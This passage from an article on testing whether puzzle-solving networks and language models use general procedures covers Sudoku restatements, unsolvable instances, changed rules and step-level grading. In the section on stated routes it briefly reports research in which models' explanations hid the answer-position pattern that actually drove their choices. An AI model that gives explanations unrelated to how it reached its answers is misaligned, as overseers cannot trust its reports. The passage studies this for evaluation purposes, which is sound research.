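where J measures how strongly a small change in the state carries over to the next state. If J is small, this is close to ∂F/∂θ, which requires only the last update and not the whole chain. For example, if the update were z → 0.1z + θ, the state would settle at θ/0.9. The exact effect of θ would be about 1.11, and the shortcut would give 1.

However, the shortcut doesn't make the network stable. HRM has to learn to stop changing a correct answer, but its training gives it little practice at this. Every step has to aim for the full solution of a very hard puzzle, and a later step has an easy task only when an earlier one happens to have nearly finished the grid.

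Ren and Liu therefore added easier copies of the training puzzles, with some blanks filled in. The failures on simple puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 54.5% to 59.9%. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the original training data had no nearly complete grids. On the hard test puzzles, HRM kept its answer once it had found the solution, so the instability seems to depend on the kind of puzzle. Either way, the original HRM had no general procedure for 9×9 Sudokus, even those with one solution, and a benchmark of only hard puzzles could not reveal this.

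Accuracy reached 96.9%, but most of the improvement came from repeated attempts. In one method, HRM solved copies of each puzzle with the digits swapped. In another, ten versions of the network, saved at different points in training, each made an attempt. Ren and Liu discarded attempts that never signalled completion and took a majority vote among the rest.

| Attempts at each puzzle | Original training | With easier puzzles added |
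|---|---|---|
| One | 54.5% | 59.9% |
| Vote over ten saved versions | 64.7% | 82.9% |
| Vote over relabelled copies | 73.2% | 81.0% |
| Both kinds of vote | – | 96.9% |

Voting works well on single-solution puzzles because all correct attempts agree. If a puzzle had several solutions, the correct attempts could split the vote and lose to a more common wrong answer.

Ren and Liu conclude that HRM's behaviour resembles guessing more than reasoning. On a single puzzle, its error typically stays level for many steps, then either drops to zero almost at once or never reaches zero. But a program that searches and backtracks can show a similar pattern, because it may keep a wrong grid for a long time and finish quickly after correcting one early choice. Randomised search also benefits from repeated attempts. HRM's failures on nearly complete grids are stronger evidence of a limited procedure.

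### Equivalent restatements

Rotating a maze or swapping the digits of a Sudoku changes how the puzzle looks, but its valid answers stay the same apart from that rotation or swap. A general procedure must solve every version, although it may return a different valid answer for each if the puzzle has more than one.

Shi and colleagues tested TRM on restated versions of instances it had already solved. They used 38 mazes, each in its seven other orientations, and 444 Sudokus, each in eight rearrangements of its grid. After 512 steps, 13 of the 266 maze runs (4.89%) and 19 of the 3,552 Sudoku runs (0.53%) ended with an invalid answer. When TRM ran again on the original instances, it failed on none of the mazes and 2 of the Sudokus (0.45%).

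Rearranging the Sudokus therefore made no clear difference. The maze result suggests that orientation matters, but the control was small. A network with a true failure rate of 4.89% would have a 15% chance of completing 38 reruns without a failure.

Restating the instances that TRM had failed was more revealing. On 42 mazes where it had settled on a wrong answer, TRM found a valid path at some point in 72.45% of runs in other orientations, compared with none of the reruns in the original orientation. On 4,320 failed Sudokus, it reached the solution in 7.60% of runs with the grid rearranged, compared with 1.13% of reruns of the original grid.

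Selecting instances by an earlier result affects both comparisons. If a network failed on 5% of orientations regardless of the maze, it would solve 95% of a maze's other orientations whether or not it had solved the first. TRM's maze results come fairly close to this pattern, so its maze failures seem to depend more on the orientation than on the maze. Most of its Sudoku failures persisted, so they seem to depend on the puzzles. These results come from one trained network per task.

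HRM is also sensitive to how a puzzle looks. In Ren and Liu's experiment, voting over relabelled copies of each puzzle raised its accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, even though it had been trained on such copies.

A restatement test can rule out dependence on a problem's particular appearance, but not dependence on the problem having only one solution. A single-solution Sudoku still has one solution after relabelling, so a solver that uses unique rectangles, a technique that assumes a single solution, can pass on every version.

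Researchers can also change the story or the numbers when they test language models. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, asked how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

Changing the numbers in a problem changes its answer, so the new version isn't strictly a restatement, but the same reasoning still solves it. Testing a model on several versions can expose a wrong rule that one version would miss. For example, if the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has, a model that always answered with the number of brothers would be right if Alice had four brothers and three sisters, but wrong if she had four brothers and two sisters.

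GPT-4 was almost always right on one of four versions and almost always wrong on another, with 60 attempts at each. Nezhurina and colleagues also asked control questions about the same families, such as how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. On these questions, the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. The models could evidently read the numbers and add them, so the difficulty was in working out the relationship.

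Some reasoning models had the same problem. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 was right 58.8% of the time on average, and its accuracy varied strongly with the numbers in the question, although it scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly. All these models date from early 2025 or before. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their variations were not diverse enough. They suspect that retrieval explains why Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the published question but failed on an unpublished variant.

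### Instances with no solution

If a procedure's stated domain includes unsolvable instances, the correct response to them is that no solution exists. Testing a model on these instances can reveal that its procedure relies on there always being a solution.

Writing a 3 in row 3, column 2, as the unique-rectangle solver did, makes the earlier two-solution 4×4 Sudoku unsolvable. The grid looks fine at first because no row, column or box contains the same digit twice.

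HardcoreLogic's 5,250 unusual logic puzzles include 1,350 that are unsolvable. Liang et al. report that language models often failed to recognise these and gave partial solutions that were clearly wrong. Models that did well on solvable puzzles were also better at recognising unsolvable ones. The stronger models failed mainly because they reasoned incorrectly or ran out of space for their answer. Weaker models tended to give a solution they had not derived. Some, such as MiniMax-M1, may also have answered "unsolvable" only because they couldn't find a solution.

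An "unsolvable" verdict is weak evidence by itself. Suppose a model solves 60% of solvable puzzles and outputs "unsolvable" whenever it doesn't find a solution. It would be correct on every unsolvable puzzle and wrong on 40% of the solvable ones. A test therefore needs both solvable and unsolvable puzzles, with a separate error rate for each. It should also include puzzles with several solutions, because a solver that relies on unique rectangles may reach a dead end on them and wrongly report that they have no solution.

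Time limits are a confound here. Showing that an instance has no solution may require ruling out every possibility, so a correct general procedure can still run out of time.

Recursive reasoning models such as HRM and TRM always return a grid, so they cannot answer "no solution" directly. Shi and colleagues took 431 Sudokus that TRM had solved and added a wrong digit to each as if it were a clue, in 16 different ways. Each original puzzle had only one solution, so none of the 6,896 altered grids had any. When TRM started afresh on these grids, it overrode the false clue and returned the original solution in 15.1% of cases, and returned some other wrong grid in the rest. TRM also produces a score that indicates whether it has finished, and a researcher could test whether that score stays low on unsolvable grids.

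### Changed rules and combined strategies

A model may have a reliable routine for ordinary Sudoku but keep using it when the rules change. A procedure that also covers puzzles with newly stated rules has to follow those rules. Testing for this difference is difficult because a new rule often makes a puzzle harder as well as unfamiliar.

Liang et al. describe a version of Minesweeper that partly avoids this problem. Normally, the number in a cell is the number of mines in the neighbouring cells. In their version, it is the number of connected clusters of mines. They added clues to keep the solution unique, and a conventional solver then needed fewer branching decisions than on the ordinary puzzles. Language models still did worse. Liang et al. suggest that the models may have struggled to track which mines were connected, but the models may instead have kept applying the old rule. Checking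 whether the wrong answers would be correct under the old rule could help separate these explanations.

A model may also know several strategies but be unable to combine them. Shahid and Rothe (2026), in *ClassicLogic*, present a benchmark for testing this with Sudoku, Futoshiki and two number puzzles, KenKen and Kakuro. For each game, it defines complex strategies in terms of simpler ones:

- A **naked pair** occurs when two cells in a row allow only the same two digits, such as 4 and 7. The solver can then cross out 4 and 7 in the rest of the row.
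- An **X-Wing** occurs when a digit can go in only two places in each of two rows, and those places are in the same two columns. The solver can cross out that digit elsewhere in both columns.
- A **Swordfish** applies the same idea to three rows and three columns.

To generate a puzzle, a program starts with a complete grid and tries removing each clue in turn. It accepts a removal only if the puzzle still has one solution and a solver limited to strategies up to the chosen difficulty can still find it. If a model solves puzzles that use simple strategies but fails when it has to combine them, the combination may be the problem.

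These two checks show that the chosen strategies are enough to solve the puzzle, but not that they are necessary. To show that a puzzle needs a Swordfish, a builder would also have to check that the restricted solver fails without it. Even then, a model could find the solution by trial and error. Because every puzzle has only one solution, a high score also would not rule out a procedure that depends on uniqueness.

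Shahid and Rothe also present the digits as handwritten images. A model may fail only because it misreads a digit, so a researcher would need to compare its results with those on the same puzzles in text.

### Inspecting the route

Two procedures can give the same answers through different steps. Nezhurina and colleagues found that weaker models sometimes made mistakes that happened to lead to the right number. They checked such answers by hand and corrected the scores.

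Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, studied 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers, many of which can be solved either by an insight or by trying many possibilities. In one, the solver has to find a six-digit number from several clues. The longest clue adds the number to its five rotations, which are made by repeatedly moving the first digit to the end. Each digit appears once in every position, so the total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416,723, that is 111,111 × 23 = 2,555,553.

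The human solution uses this shortcut at the start to reduce the number of candidates, whereas OpenAI's o3 used the clue only as a final check and added up all six numbers. Scoring only the final number would not reveal this difference.

Han and colleagues had o3 judge whether the written solutions of seven models used brute force. All seven models sometimes used it, even on problems where the human solution did not, though the larger models used it less often. A prompt that asked for rigorous mathematics and discouraged brute force reduced its use, and adding a hint reduced it further. The procedure a model uses therefore depends partly on the prompt, and one run may not show what the model usually does or could do.

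Brute force can be a general procedure. A search that tries every possibility will solve any solvable Sudoku given enough time, while the unique-rectangle technique is a clever insight that can fail when a puzzle has two solutions. Han and colleagues prefer insight because exhaustive search becomes impractical on larger problems. That is a good reason to study how a model reaches its answer, but how much work a procedure needs is a separate question from whether it depends on a unique solution.

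Researchers can also ask a model to state the rule behind its answer. Beger and colleagues did this in 2025 with ConceptARC, whose tasks each rely on a simple concept, such as inside and outside. When the grids came as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their stated rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did and relied more on superficial features. When the grids came as images, accuracy fell sharply, but many of the stated rules still captured the concept, though the models often failed to apply them correctly. Judged by the stated rules, accuracy alone could therefore overstate a model's grasp of the concepts with text and understate it with images.

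Grading each step of a mathematical argument is a stricter test than grading only the final answer. IneqMath, a 2025 benchmark by Sheng and colleagues, turns inequality proofs into questions with easily checked answers, such as the best constant in an inequality. A model can sometimes find this constant by trying a few numbers, without proving that the inequality holds in every other case. When every step also had to be sound, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points, and even o1 scored below 10%. A correct constant was therefore poor evidence of a correct proof, at least for the models of that time.

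### People who could explain their strategy

*Systematic human learning and generalization from a brief tutorial with explanatory feedback* (Nam and McClelland, 2023) tested whether people who can describe a valid strategy also do better on new puzzles. The researchers used one example to teach 271 adults with no Sudoku experience to find hidden singles. The participants then had 25 practice puzzles with explanations of their mistakes, followed by 64 test puzzles. Some test puzzles used different digits, moved the target cell or switched from rows to columns.

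The puzzles were designed so that wrong answers also revealed something about a person's strategy. Two digits appeared three times each in the grid, and one of them was correct. A person who chose randomly among all nine digits would be right 11.1% of the time. Avoiding digits already in the highlighted row or column would raise this to 16.7%, and choosing between the two frequent digits would raise it to 50%. Most people who did not learn the full method ended up near 50%, and their mistakes were mostly the other frequent digit.

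By the end of practice, 88 participants met the researchers' standard for learning a successful strategy. They transferred it well. Changing the digits had almost no effect, and switching between rows and columns mainly slowed them down at first.

After the test, Nam and McClelland asked participants to explain how they had solved a final puzzle. Among 80 consistently successful participants who got that puzzle right, 60 described a valid strategy and 20 gave unclear explanations. On the test puzzles, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for those who described a valid strategy as for those who gave unclear explanations. The group with valid strategies had done worse during practice, so it wasn't simply better at the task from the start.

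This supports looking at explanations as well as scores, but it doesn't show that being able to explain a strategy caused the better transfer. People who put more effort into the test may also have written clearer explanations. The 20 people with unclear explanations had still learned to solve the puzzles, so a poor explanation doesn't mean that someone lacks a working procedure.

### When the stated route is not the one used

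A model may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed language models multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations did not mention the pattern.

People's explanations have a similar problem. Nam and McClelland also collected explanations from participants who had apparently guessed between the two frequent digits throughout the test but got the final puzzle right. Raters judged 12% of these explanations valid. Some of these people may have understood the method only at the end, but even then, a valid explanation didn't describe how they had answered most of the puzzles.

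The same doubt applies to the brainteasers, because a prompt that discourages brute force may change how a model solves a problem or only how it writes up the solution.

This objection matters less for step-level grading. An unsound proof is unsound however the model produced it, so grading the steps is a fair test of the proof even if it provides little evidence about the computation inside the model. The objection matters more when a researcher uses a rule the model has stated to predict its answers on other instances. The researcher can test the prediction by applying the rule to new instances, including some where a likely alternative gives a different answer, and comparing the results with the model's answers. If they often differ, the model isn't reliably following the rule it stated.

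Another option is to change an intermediate step and see whether the answer changes. If someone replaces an important step with a wrong one and the model still gives the same answer, it may not have needed that step, or it may have corrected the error.

HRM and TRM do not write out their steps, but researchers can change their internal states directly. Shi and colleagues did this with 239 Sudokus on which TRM had settled on a wrong answer. On rearranged versions of these puzzles, TRM found the solution in 35.41% of runs when it started afresh and in none when it started from the state in which it had become stuck. The internal state therefore affected whether TRM could recover. Changing the state gives more direct evidence than only describing it, though it does not identify the full procedure.

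The table lists what each test can help rule out when a model passes, and the main reason for caution in interpreting the result.

| Diagnostic | Alternative it can help rule out | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Add solutions | A procedure that works only on forced answers | The number of clues also changes |
| Make instances easier | A procedure that works only on hard instances | Easy instances may look unfamiliar |
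| Restate instances | Dependence on wording, labels or orientation | Researchers may select instances by earlier results |
| Change the numbers | A wrong rule that happens to give the right number | Some numbers may be harder to work with |
| Remove all solutions | An assumption that an answer always exists | A model may say "unsolvable" whenever its search fails |
| Change the rules | A fixed routine for the usual rules | The new rules may require harder deductions |
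| Require combined strategies | Strategies that work only separately | Trial and error may also solve the puzzle |
| Grade each step | A correct answer from an unsound argument | The grader may make mistakes |
| Compare stated and intended rules | A correct answer based on superficial features | The model may not use the rule it states |
| Change an intermediate step or state | Steps or states that do not affect the answer | The model may correct the change, or the change may disrupt it |
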